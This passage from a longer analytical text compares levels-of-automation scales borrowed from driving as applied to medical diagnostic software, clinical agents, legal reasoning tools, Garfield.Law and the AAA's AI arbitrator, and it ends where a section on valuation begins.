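Diagnostic software produces information, so the difference between continuous and discrete control does not help much in ranking it. Medical software is usually divided into assistive and autonomous. In *Approaching autonomy in medical artificial intelligence* (2020), Danielle Bitterman, Hugo Aerts and Raymond Mak thought this division useful for deciding who pays and who is liable, but too coarse for judging risk, so they suggested five levels. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists them as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation.

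At the first two levels, the software presents data or offers advice and the clinician makes the decision, while from level 3 the software makes it. Bitterman and colleagues based the levels on who monitors the patient and responds to medical events, who is the expected backup, and how narrowly the software is tied to a branch of medicine, a health system and a group of patients. These correspond to the criteria in the driving scale of who watches the road, who is the fallback and what the operating conditions are. At level 3 a clinician is the backup. Level 4 software no longer depends on one, but it works only in particular settings. Level 5 software would work in any medical setting. Bitterman and colleagues considered this unlikely in the near term because developers would have to repeat the clinical evaluation for every new field and population.

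They also advised developers to test a system as an assistive tool before evaluating it as an autonomous one. This order is sensible for safety, but a good result at the assistive stage may partly reflect clinicians catching the software's errors, so the later evaluation has to measure the software alone.

*Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a summary on the website of a Harvard research programme, calls the five levels a "risk-based model" meant to inform regulation and clinical evaluation. *When Doctors and AI Interact* argues that it is hard to say in what sense a medical algorithm is autonomous, because many people contribute, directly or indirectly, to the instructions it follows. The same objection applies to automated cars. A level can still usefully record that no clinician looks at the result, but the objection is a reason not to treat a high level as proof that no human choices shaped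 the diagnosis.

The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes Current Procedural Terminology, the codes American doctors use to describe their services when billing insurers. An appendix that took effect in 2022 classifies the work a machine does for a doctor as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, and divides the autonomous category into three levels.

| AMA category | What the machine's output must do | What is left to the doctor |
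|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detect clinically relevant data, without analysis or a conclusion | Interpret the data and report |
| Augmentative | Analyse or measure the data to give a clinically meaningful output | Interpret the output and report |
| Autonomous I | Give a conclusion and offer options for diagnosis or treatment | Act to put an option into effect, or contest it |
| Autonomous II | Give a conclusion and start diagnosis or treatment, with an alert or a chance to override | Override it, and sometimes act to put it into effect |
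| Autonomous III | Give a conclusion and start treatment | Take the initiative to contest it |

Software that examines a lung scan does assistive work if it circles a spot for the radiologist to look at, and augmentative work if it also measures the spot and calculates how fast it has grown. Its work is autonomous if it interprets the scan and reaches a clinically meaningful conclusion without a doctor's involvement at the time. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* similarly distinguishes a tool that shows radiologists the probability that an X-ray is abnormal from one that identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports itself.

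Within the autonomous category, the step from I to II resembles the one from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Under I, nothing happens to the patient until a doctor acts, whereas under II something may happen unless a doctor objects. The categories do not specify operating conditions or measure accuracy, probably because a billing code has a narrower purpose. An insurer needs to know whether a doctor did the interpreting, because it pays doctors for that work.

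### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness. Treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many miss them. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, makes the examination available at the clinics where patients already go for their diabetes. The FDA authorized its marketing in April 2018.

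A member of the clinic's staff, who needs a few hours of training but no background in eye care, takes two photographs of each retina. The software checks their quality and prompts the staff member to retake any poor ones. It then gives one of two results. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient should be tested again in twelve months. If the photographs remain unusable, the software gives no result, and the patient needs an ordinary eye examination.

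A specialist will examine everyone with a positive result and can correct a false alarm, but might not examine the eyes of a patient with a negative result for a year. The software's negative results are therefore close to final, even though they have the same level of automation as its positive results, which are provisional. ChestLink, which the European Union has approved, reports normal chest X-rays automatically, so its autonomy also lies in deciding which patients a specialist need not check.

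Michael Abramoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company behind IDx-DR, led the main trial, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abramoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The investigators enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary care sites in the United States. Clinic staff ran the system. Separately, certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic photographs and a scan that shows swelling, and an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The investigators compared the software's results with those grades, a demanding standard because the graders' images showed much more than the software's.

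For the 819 people with complete results, the system detected 87.2% of those who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 90.7% of those who did not. Both figures exceeded the investigators' targets of 85% and 82.5%, though the margin of error for the detection rate (81.8% to 91.2%) extends below its target. The system could give a result for 96.1% of patients.

About 24% of the people in the trial had the disease. At that rate, the system would correctly refer 209 of every 1,000 patients, miss 31 who had the disease and refer 71 who didn't. In a clinic where only 10% have the disease, the same accuracy would produce 87 correct referrals and 84 unnecessary ones per 1,000 patients, so nearly half the positive results would be wrong, even though the software would be just as autonomous. The trial measured agreement with the reading centre on one occasion, which doesn't show whether patients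 kept their specialist appointments or whether fewer of them lost their sight.

The FDA's conditions of use limit the system to adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It is unsuitable for anyone who has persistent loss of vision, blurred vision or floaters, or who has had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. Pregnant patients should not use it, because retinopathy can worsen quickly in pregnancy. The system does not detect other eye diseases, so a patient with glaucoma can receive a correct negative result for retinopathy.

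Because the system has limits like these, the questions used to classify automated driving suit it better than they suit most medical devices. It has defined operating conditions, and its fallback is to give no result and send the patient for an ordinary examination, which takes time but leaves the patient roughly as safe as before. That suggests level 4 on Bitterman and colleagues' scale. Yet *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* describes the same system as "full automation", the most advanced level. That label fits the reading of the photographs, which the software does alone, but not a level 5 that covers any medical setting. Among the AMA's autonomous categories, the system seems closest to I, since somebody at the clinic still has to arrange the referral.

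*Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines autonomous healthcare systems as those that make clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. This definition covers liability as well as the division of work, so two identical programs could differ in autonomy if their makers' contracts assigned liability differently.

### Levels for clinical agents

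Retinal screening software performs one task on one kind of photograph. A clinical agent, usually a program built around a large language model, plans several steps towards a goal and uses other software to carry them out. It might read a patient's notes, retrieve an old scan, run a program that measures a tumour, and draft a report. Its tasks can change from one patient to the next, which makes it harder to assign a fixed level of automation.

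In *BehaviorSFT*, Kim, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapted SAE's six driving levels for healthcare agents and kept the term "operational design domain". They were interested in proactivity, meaning whether an agent only answers questions or also raises problems nobody asked about, such as a prescription for a drug the patient is allergic to. Their levels resemble SAE's but divide the work differently from level 3 upwards.

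| Level | In the driving standard | In Kim and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed, and the driver watches the road | The agent does specific tasks on request, such as summarising test results, and the clinician watches it |
| 3 | The system watches the road, and a person must be ready to take over | The agent suggests diagnoses or tests unprompted, and the clinician watches both the agent and the clinical situation |
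| 4 | The system is its own fallback | The agent makes most routine decisions, such as adjusting a dose within limits, and the clinician is the fallback |
| 5 | The system has no limits on its operating conditions | The agent does everything within its defined scope |

A clinician at Kim and colleagues' level 3 has to keep watching, which a driver at SAE's level 3 does not, so the clinician's role is more like a driver's at level 2. Their level 4 still relies on a clinician when the agent leaves its operating conditions, much as SAE's level 3 relies on the person in the driving seat. Their level 5 also limits the agent's operating conditions, a limit that SAE removes at level 5. Someone who learned the levels from cars could easily expect a "level 4" clinical agent to handle its own failures.

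Kim and colleagues used the levels to explain why agents need to learn when to volunteer information. Their experiments tested a training method, not whether clinicians could apply the levels. They generated 142,496 tasks from 6,876 published cases and trained language models to choose between answering only what was asked and volunteering more. Three doctors then compared three agents' answers on 24 tasks. On average, they ranked the trained agent best, but they gave the highest score for appropriate initiative to an agent that had only been given instructions. With three doctors and so few tasks, neither result is strong evidence that an agent is ready for level 3.

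Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, reduced the number of levels to three after surveying more than 300 studies, most of them on medical imaging. At level 1, "assisted", an agent answers queries or drafts parts of a report, and a clinician confirms every decision. At level 2, "cooperative", the agent breaks a job into steps, chooses tools and presents a combined result, which the clinician reviews before anyone acts on it. At level 3, "fully autonomous", it runs a whole process, from checking scan quality to booking the follow-up appointment, and calls on a person only for exceptions.

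A clinician approves the result at both level 1 and level 2, but at level 2 the agent does more beforehand. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, level 2 has more automation in gathering and analysing information, but no more in making the decision. The distinction is useful because a radiologist who reviews a finished diagnosis may know less about how it was reached than one who asked for each measurement.

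Level 3 therefore requires both independence from a clinician and a very wide task. Zhu and colleagues find that no current system fully reaches it. The retinal system has worked without a specialist since 2018, but it does too little of the process to qualify. A scale meant for agents can perhaps leave out such a narrow device. Even so, the lack of level 3 systems is better evidence of how narrow today's systems are than of whether machines already make diagnoses alone.

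Dentists have a version closer to the driving standard. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) replaces the operational design domain with a "clinical operating domain" and lists it separately from the authority to decide and the form of oversight. At level 1, software may mark a possible cavity on an X-ray but cannot take any action. At level 2, it may recommend a treatment plan, which the dentist must approve or reject. Because the operating domain has its own column, a practice can see that two level 2 products suit different work.

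Some writers no longer rely on a single scale. Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, describe clinical software along eight dimensions, only one of which is the authority it has been given. They argue that success at one combination of patient, setting and task is weak evidence of success at another. For much the same reason, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) recommends four linked dimensions for robots.

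### 184 trials or six

Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, examined ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register of clinical studies, to find out how much autonomy researchers are testing. He searched it with a broad list of keywords, then used a language model to judge whether each study involved AI. A second model reviewed the doubtful cases, and manual review settled those that remained uncertain. By the end of April 2026 this had identified 8,532 studies. About half were observational, so "trial" here does not always mean that anyone received a different treatment.

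A language model then labelled each study from its register description, and one of the labels was a level of autonomy from 1 to 4. Level 1 software runs silently without affecting care, and level 2 software advises a clinician. Level 3 software is built into the clinic's routine and may, for example, reorder a queue of patients. Level 4 software changes a treatment, such as the rate of an infusion, without a person approving each change.

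The model placed 184 studies at level 4, about 2% of the total. Roughly 125 of them concerned automatic control of blood sugar in diabetes, in which a sensor repeatedly measures glucose, a program calculates a dose of insulin, and a pump delivers it. Smaller groups concerned anaesthesia, breathing support, blood pressure and electrical stimulation of the nervous system. In all these applications, an instrument can measure fairly continuously whether the last adjustment worked, which isn't possible for most diagnoses.

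One of the 184 gives a program control of the sedative during surgical abortion. The program monitors vital signs and depth of sedation and adjusts the infusion throughout, with no anaesthesiologist involved in dosing decisions. Experienced anaesthesiologists adjust the drug in the comparison group. The program uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices from feedback on their results.

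Rokach also had the studies labelled by maturity, in five stages from tests on old data to "semi-autonomous clinical operation". Only six studies reached the top stage. He defined that stage by reference to level 4 of the autonomy scale, so this count should nearly match the autonomy count of 184. He attributes the discrepancy to inconsistent descriptions in the register's free text, and considers 184 the more reliable figure.

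That may well be right, but the maturity ladder probably contributed too. It combines how independently the software acts with the type of study. A trial that compares an automatic insulin pump with ordinary treatment fits the top stage because of the pump, but it could also fit the "interventional" stage in the middle because it is a trial. A model that had to choose one label could reasonably choose the middle one. The labels for diabetes and other hormonal diseases fit this guess, since 52% of those studies were placed at the interventional stage and only three at the top.

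The figure of 184 also needs some caution. Rokach describes assigning the autonomy levels in two passes over the records but reports no comparison with human coders. The labelling by specialty assigned 1,994 studies to ear, nose and throat medicine and only 1,295 to cancer, which is surprising enough to be worth checking by hand. Researchers also disagree about what counts as AI. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* excludes insulin pumps from autonomous AI because they follow relatively simple predefined rules. Without the blood sugar studies, about 59 studies would remain at level 4.

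### What the medical scales keep and drop

On all these scales, the machine does more and the professional does less as the level rises. The scales differ in how much they keep of the two features that gave the driving levels their practical meaning.

| Scale | Operating conditions | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, surgical robots | Left to a separate "context for use" | A doctor is involved up to level 4, with no rule for what happens if she cannot respond |
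| Lee and colleagues, surgical robots | Not part of the level | At level 4 the robot may ask for help but must be able to finish without it |
| Bitterman and colleagues, diagnostic software | Field of medicine, health system and patients | A clinician at level 3 |
| AMA, billing | None | None, though some categories include a chance to override |
| Kim and colleagues, agents | Kept from driving | A clinician at levels 3 and 4 |
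| Zhu and colleagues, agents | Not part of the level | At level 3 the agent passes exceptions to a person |

Sheridan and Verplank's levels 7 to 9 differ in what the machine reports after it acts. This distinction has almost disappeared from medical scales, and none of those in the table uses it. An insulin pump that shows the patient's doctor every dose could have the same level as one that shows none, although the doctor could notice a pattern of bad doses only with the first.

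Medical scales have also mostly dropped the separate stages of a decision, and this is clearest in the broad category of decision support. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, argue that the name is misleading because most such tools give doctors a ready-made conclusion that competes with their own judgement. They prefer software that helps doctors reason, for instance by tracking how a child with a suspected severe infection changes over time. A program that displays this trend and one that gives a diagnosis of sepsis can both count as decision support, because the doctor makes the decision in each case.

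SAE insisted that its levels describe a design and carry no legal or moral weight. Medical writers have been much more willing to attach consequences to levels. Bitterman and colleagues tied their levels to risk, the dental framework gives each level a risk rating, Lee and colleagues want regulatory standards to reflect the levels, and the AMA's categories exist to describe services for payment. Whether a company presents its product as support or as autonomous may therefore affect what evidence it has to produce and who gets paid for using it. This could give companies a reason to dispute a product's level that the builders of undersea arms did not have in 1978.

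## Law: legal reasoning, legal services and adjudication

The most explicit adaptation of the driving levels to law is a scale for software that performs legal reasoning. Lance Eliot, an AI scientist and fellow of Stanford University's centre for legal informatics, proposed it in *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (2020). The scale has seven levels, numbered 0 to 6, and is modelled on SAE's driving standard. Eliot complained that without an agreed scale, vendors could make misleading and sometimes false claims about their products.

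| Level | Eliot's examples or description | Role of the software | State in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | Work by hand and on paper | None | In use |
| 1. Simple assistance | Word processing, spreadsheets, online legal documents | Assistant | Widely in use |
| 2. Advanced assistance | Searches in ordinary language, machine learning that predicts the outcome of cases | Assistant | Some in use |
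| 3. Semi-autonomous | Knowledge-based systems and machine learning that analyse legal questions | Assistant | Mostly prototypes and research |
| 4. Domain autonomous | Reasons alone within a particular area of law | Adviser | None |
| 5. Fully autonomous | Reasons alone in every area of law | Adviser | None |
| 6. Superhuman | Reasons better than people do | More than an adviser | Unknown whether anyone can build it |

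### What separates the levels

Eliot started with as few levels as he could and checked whether each addition was necessary. He began with two levels, one for no legal reasoning by machine and one for some, then added a top level. Next he separated ordinary automation from autonomy, and divided ordinary automation into simple and advanced. He hesitated over level 3 because some people think a system is either autonomous or not, and that a category in between invites abuse. He kept it because he thought some software does fall in between.

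The boundaries between the lower levels are imprecise. Eliot discussed whether a fax machine belongs at level 0 or level 1 and decided that it hardly matters, since no vendor would advertise either. Vendors do have a reason to claim level 2 over level 1, or level 3 over level 2. Eliot considered listing every kind of legal product under its level, but settled for a "reasonableness test" of whether a claim fits the general spirit of the scale. He suggested that a standards body might one day certify products.

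This leaves a lot open. In a tenant's dispute with her landlord, for example, a program that uses machine learning to predict that the tenant will probably win is at level 2, while one that uses it to analyse her lease is at level 3. Many products would do both, and their makers would presumably choose the higher level.

Eliot also meant to keep particular techniques out of his definitions, which is sensible because techniques change, but his examples refer to specific techniques. His first example of level 3 is a knowledge-based system, which applies rules that experts have written down, while he places prediction by machine learning at level 2. TAXMAN, an experimental legal program from the 1970s, could therefore rank above a program that predicts the results of today's cases very accurately.

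In the driving standard, each boundary between levels marks a change in who does what. In the legal scale, the lawyer's role changes only between levels 3 and 4, when the software begins to reason alone. At levels 1 to 3, a lawyer does the reasoning with the software's assistance, and the levels differ in how sophisticated that assistance is. The scale therefore can't distinguish a program that suggests a letter from one that sends the letter unless somebody objects. Sheridan and Verplank devoted several levels to this distinction.

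### Areas of law as operating conditions

Eliot's level 4 borrows most directly from driving. He replaced operating conditions with areas of law, so a level 4 legal system reasons by itself only within a certain "domain". His examples include bankruptcy, immigration, family and tax law. A second list, sorted by function, includes contracts, discovery (the exchange of evidence before a trial) and legal research.

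Eliot acknowledged that lawyers have no agreed list of domains and that any domain can contain smaller ones. Property law, for example, contains the law of leases, which contains the law of repairs to rented homes. A developer could keep dividing a domain until it was so small that autonomy within it was trivial. Eliot left this problem to later research, noting that SAE had not fixed the boundaries of operating conditions either and that people use its levels anyway.

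The comparison with driving is weaker than that reply suggests, because a legal problem can move outside a system's domain without any visible sign. A car's sensors can detect rain, and its map shows where the motorway ends. Suppose a dismissed worker asks an employment-law system whether to accept a settlement. If she is in the country on a work visa, the date her employment ends may determine whether she can stay, which is a question of immigration law. The system will detect this only if it asks about her visa, and a system built purely for employment law may not include that question. Eliot did not carry over SAE's idea of a fallback, so the scale also doesn't specify what a level 4 system should do once it detects that it is outside its domain.

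The SAE scale specifies operating conditions at every level from 1 to 4, whereas the legal scale specifies domains only at level 4. A tool that handles only parking fines and one that handles any civil claim can therefore both be ranked level 3, although a law firm choosing between them would want to know the difference.

The order of the top levels also assumes that software will become reliable in one area of law before it covers them all. Chatbots built on large language models covered almost every area first, and their answers are still not reliable enough to use without review. They have the breadth of level 5 but need a reviewer, as software at level 2 or 3 does.

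### The superhuman level

The SAE scale has no level for a car that drives better than any person, so an exceptionally safe level 5 car is still at level 5. Eliot added his level 6 for completeness, in case AI someday surpasses human intelligence, and called it a placeholder. He took no position on whether AI will, and conceded that nobody can yet describe how such a system would reason.

Level 6 is an odd fit with the six levels below it because it ranks software by how well it performs, while they rank it by how much it does and how widely. A program that calculated inheritance tax more accurately than any accountant, but could do nothing else, would be superhuman at that task and still be rated level 4.

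Level 6 would also be hard to recognise. Showing that software reasons about law better than the best judges would require a way to tell better legal answers from worse ones without relying on judges' opinions. Driving has an independent measure, since engineers could show that a car drives better than people by counting crashes over enough miles.

### What the task is, and what counts as a mistake

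Eliot's scale covers "all forms of legal reasoning", a term he found hard to define. He could not define it as everything lawyers do, because that includes tasks such as adding up billable hours. He used the American Bar Association's model definition of legal practice, which names four kinds of work: advising people on their legal rights and duties, preparing documents that affect those rights, representing people before a court or similar body, and negotiating for them. He added the reasoning of judges and, more doubtfully, of jurors. The scale therefore has to rank both programs that fill in leases and programs that decide whether a defendant is guilty.

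SAE could leave out the choice of destination because passengers normally know where they want to go, but legal clients often don't know what outcome they want. A client whose business partner has cheated him may want his money back, an apology, or never to see the man again, and a good part of his lawyer's work is finding out which of these he can get through the law and at what cost. If the legal scale excluded the choice of goal, it would exclude much of the work covered by the first item in the bar association's definition.

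It is harder still to agree on what counts as a mistake. Eliot's *The Next Era of American Law* (2020) describes two theories of what judges do. Under legal formalism, they apply the rules to the facts without regard to social interests or public policy. Under legal realism, they also take those interests into account. Suppose a 1985 lease forbids the tenant to carry on business in a flat, and the present tenant works there on a laptop for an insurance company. A program concludes that she is in breach. A strict formalist might accept that answer because it follows the words of the lease. A realist might call it wrong because hardly any judge would now evict someone for answering emails at home. No further facts about the flat would settle their disagreement, and the paper leaves the debate between the two theories open. If a scale defines autonomy as reasoning on a par with a trained person,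 trained people who disagree about legal reasoning can also disagree about whether a program meets that definition.

Anyone can check for some legal errors, such as a missed filing deadline, a wrong sum or a citation to a case that does not exist. The levels of driving automation transfer reasonably well to tasks of this kind, because a developer can test the software and state the conditions under which it works. They are poorly suited to advice and judgment, the tasks people usually have in mind when they ask whether a machine could replace a lawyer.

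### Categories for courts

Writers on courts have often focused on how technology affects the institution rather than on what the machine does. In *Judge v Robot?* (2018), the Australian legal scholar Tania Sourdin divides technology in the justice system into supportive, replacement and disruptive types. Supportive technology informs and advises the people involved; for example, a website might explain to a tenant how to bring a claim. Replacement technology takes over something people used to do, or used to do in person, as when a video link replaces the courtroom. Disruptive technology changes how judges work and can produce different forms of justice, for instance if litigants begin to settle their cases based on a computer's prediction.

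These categories rank technologies by how much they change the justice system, not by how much of the work a machine does. A video hearing is a replacement technology, but it would be at level 1 of Eliot's scale because the computer only carries sound and pictures, and a judge decides as before. A program that predicts outcomes is at level 2 because it only assists, but it could be disruptive if so many people relied on it that few disputes reached a judge. The category depends on how people use the technology, so the same program could be supportive in one country and disruptive in another.

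The categories are loose, and some tools fall into two of them. For example, an online form supports the litigant who fills it in and replaces the clerk who used to type up the details. The categories also don't specify whether a person has to approve what the machine does. Still, a ministry of justice deciding what to buy probably needs to know how its courts would change more than how sophisticated the machine is.

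In *An Impact Model of AI on the Principles of Justice*, Eliot (2020) set his seven levels against seven principles that Richard Susskind had used to assess online courts. These include that judges follow the law, both sides get a hearing, everyone can afford to go to court, and the cost of a case is in proportion to what is at stake. Eliot labelled the effects of levels 0 to 2 "traditional", reasoning that people already know the effects of conventional automation. This seems to overlook that a cheap and fairly simple tool could do more for people who cannot afford a lawyer than a sophisticated one that only large firms buy.

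### Garfield and the small debt

Garfield.Law is a firm in Tunbridge Wells that helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its prices start at £2 for a "polite chaser" letter, according to the Law Gazette. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised the firm in 2025 after a process that took eight months. It was the first purely AI-based firm the SRA had allowed to provide regulated legal services, according to LegalTechTalk's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm*. The New Law Journal reports that the firm acts only for claimants, who can use it directly or through another law firm.

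Suppose a customer owes a roofer £6,000. The roofer uploads her invoice and the contract. The software assesses whether she has a viable claim and checks that she isn't too late to bring it, according to The Law Reporters' *The World's First AI-Driven Law Firm Approved in England and Wales*. It then drafts a letter demanding payment. If the customer replies, the software can draft an answer or an offer to settle. If he still doesn't pay, it drafts a claim form for the small claims court. The roofer must approve each document before it is sent. The service guides her as far as the trial, where a judge decides.

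Under the SRA's conditions, the software may not propose case law, because large language models are prone to inventing it, and may take a step only with the client's approval. Named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's professional standards, as The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* reports. The SRA also examined how the firm checks the quality of its work, protects confidential information and avoids conflicts of interest. Solicitors Journal's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* mentions an initial period of monitoring and supervision.

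Each letter is at level 5 of the ten, since the computer acts once a person approves. The roofer knows better than any solicitor whether she finished the roof and whether the customer has paid, but she probably cannot tell whether the letter claims the right rate of interest or threatens something the law doesn't allow. The solicitors who could tell are accountable for the firm, but that doesn't mean they approve each letter before it goes out. When an official description mentions "human approval", it therefore helps to ask who approves and what that person can check.

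Garfield also stresses on its website that it gives no advice on the merits of a case, The Global Legal Post reports. This seems to conflict with the account of software that assesses whether a claim is viable, but they may both be true if the software only applies fixed checks, such as the time limit, and doesn't estimate the client's chances at trial. Still, telling a roofer that she is too late to claim on an old invoice is about as decisive as advice on the merits can be.

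Suppose the customer replies that the new roof leaks and he wants £15,000 for a ruined ceiling. A simple debt has become a dispute about workmanship, and his claim exceeds the firm's £10,000 limit. In driving terms, the case may now be outside the system's operating conditions. Someone has to notice this and hand the case to a lawyer. The roofer's approval is a poor safeguard, because she may well think the complaint is nonsense and tell the software to carry on. Garfield seems closest to level 3 on Eliot's scale, but the scale doesn't record the limit or what happens beyond it.

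### An arbitrator that drafts the award

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, called an award. Courts can usually enforce these awards. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large arbitration provider, launched what it calls an AI arbitrator, trained on more than 1,500 of its construction awards. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reported in May 2026 that the AAA planned to extend it to other disputes during the year, but in September Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) still described it as a product for construction disputes that need no hearing. The AAA considers it unsuitable for cases with live witnesses or complex factual issues.

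The table combines the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) with the step-by-step account in The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026).

| Step | What the software does | What a person does | If that person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Confirms the claim and notifies the other side | The claimant describes the dispute and pays $2,500 | There is no case |
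| Consent | Nothing | The respondent agrees to the process | The AAA uses its ordinary procedure if the contract provides for it |
| Evidence | Summarises each side's claims, documents and legal authorities | Each side files its material and checks the summaries | The case usually continues without that side's material |
| Appointment | Selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster | The arbitrator discloses any conflict of interest, and either party may object | The appointment stands |
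| Case summary | Summarises the whole dispute and its main issues | The parties may comment | The case continues without comments |
| Analysis | Analyses each issue | The arbitrator reads the summary and comments, and confirms the structure of the analysis | The analysis does not begin |
| Award | Drafts a decision with brief reasons, including any damages and costs | The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it, and signs | There is no award |
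| Correction | Nothing | A party may ask the arbitrator to fix a clerical or arithmetical error | The award stands |

Four of these actions are required. The claimant must file, the respondent must consent, and the arbitrator must confirm the structure and later sign the award. The other actions are optional, and the case proceeds without them. A respondent who consents and then does nothing further can lose without having filed any documents.

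The software chooses the arbitrator who will check its work. It picks from a list that the AAA has drawn up, and a party can object on grounds such as bias. If an objection removes the arbitrator, the software picks the next one.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) describes the drafting of the award in two ways. Under its rules, both parties consent to having the AI arbitrator "make a preliminary decision" that the human arbitrator reviews and finalises. On its *AI Arbitrator* web page, the AAA presents the software mainly as a tool for analysis and summary, with a human arbitrator always making the decision. Both descriptions fit the procedure, since the draft has no force until the arbitrator signs it, but they suggest different jobs for the arbitrator. The arbitrator could read the file and form a view before using the draft to save typing, or could read the draft first and look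 for errors. The procedure allows either, though the schedule favours the second. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, unless the AAA extends it, and the arbitrator has to consider those comments, the analysis and the draft in that time.

The parties see the case summary but not the analysis of the issues or the draft award, so they cannot tell how much the arbitrator changed. This matters more now that a Canadian court has set aside an award for overreliance on AI, as Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the human arbitrator is ultimately responsible for catching mistakes before the award is issued.

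There is little evidence yet of how the system performs. The AAA reports "early results" on its website of cases 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper. It gave the same figures in its FAQ in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing. By March 2026 the AI arbitrator had not issued a single award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so the savings cannot have come from completed cases. The AAA gave Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* a more hopeful estimate of 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 50% at the low end of the ranges and 40% at the high end. Under the rules, two parties who used all the time allowed would take at least 45 business days, or nine weeks, even with no counterclaim and no extensions. The published figures do not include how often arbitrators change the drafts,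 which would be the most useful thing to know about the human review.

The AAA also sells a tool that uses the software's reasoning without an arbitrator. The Resolution Simulator, which the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced in March, gives one party a simulated decision in a commercial or construction dispute before anyone files a claim. The user supplies the material and the software produces the result, so the machine's share of the decision is larger than in the arbitration itself. A scale based on that share ranks the simulator above the AI arbitrator, although most people would worry more about the AI arbitrator because it can cost them money, while the simulated decision isn't binding.

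### One case, several levels

Eliot recognised that a law office can do some tasks by hand, others at level 1 and others at level 2 or higher, and he objected to giving the whole office one number. Tasks within a single case can also differ in level. The next table divides a case into six tasks and gives each the nearest level on the 2000 version of the ten-level scale, where level 1 means no help from the computer.

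| Task | A debt claim through Garfield | A dispute before the AI arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| Researching case law | The software may not propose any (1) | The parties find the authorities, and the software summarises them (1 for the search) |
| Drafting the parties' documents | The software drafts, and the client approves (5) | The parties write their own (1) |
| Advising on the merits | The firm offers none (1) | Outside the process, though either side can buy a simulated decision beforehand |
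| Filing | A step goes ahead once the client approves (5) | A party files, and the software then notifies the other side by itself (7 for the notice) |
| Choosing who decides | The court (1) | The software, unless an objection succeeds (6) |
| Deciding | A judge (1) | The software proposes an award, and the arbitrator decides (4) |

Garfield automates the claimant's paperwork and leaves the decision to a judge, while the AI arbitrator leaves the paperwork to the parties and automates much of the work behind the decision. If both vendors advertised "level 5 legal AI", a buyer could not tell from the label which of these tasks each system automates, which is the first thing a small builder with an unpaid invoice would need to know.

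Some of the assigned levels are debatable. The arbitrator can rewrite the whole draft, and one who decides the case before opening it hardly gets a suggestion from it, while one who signs it unread is closer to level 5. The level assigned to "deciding" therefore depends on an assumption about how the arbitrator works, much as SAE's level 2 depends on the assumption that the driver is watching the road.

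Eliot would also assign some of the levels differently. He wanted them to describe the general state of the technology, so a task that an office chooses to do by hand isn't at level 0 if software for it exists. On that view, legal research in a Garfield case would rank at the level of the best research software on the market. But the SRA barred Garfield from proposing case law, so that level would not describe the service the roofer gets.

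A mistake in one task can also pass into the next, whatever their levels of automation. A lawyer might research a point with a chatbot and then write her argument entirely herself. If the chatbot has invented a case, that case still ends up in her argument. Courts have punished lawyers for citing invented cases. In the AI arbitrator's workflow, a summary that leaves out a contractor's best argument could affect the list of issues, then the analysis, and then the draft award. The contractor can spot the omission when he reviews the summary. If he misses it, the arbitrator will find it only by going back to the contractor's original filing.

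## Valuation: automated models, hybrid reports and levels of assurance

A valuer's conclusion is usually a single sum of money, so software can imitate it more easily than a lawyer's advice. It is also easier to test, because comparing many estimates with sale prices shows how far the estimates tend to miss, even though a single sale cannot settle what a house was worth. Even so, valuers have not adopted a numbered scale of automation. They mostly grade their products by what the person does or by how far a client can rely on the figure.

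People commission valuations when they need to know what a property is worth and have no reliable sale price to go by. A bank has to know whether it could recover its loan by selling the house. A divorcing couple may have to divide the value of a home that one of them is keeping. A tax office cannot simply accept the sale price when a father sells a flat to his daughter. Valuers have three standard methods, which Teikari, Jarrell and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Architecture of Trust*. They can compare the property with similar ones that sold recently, add the value of the land to the cost of rebuilding (less depreciation), or work out what the future rent is worth today. They usually use the first method for houses and the third for offices and shops.

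### How a model produces a figure

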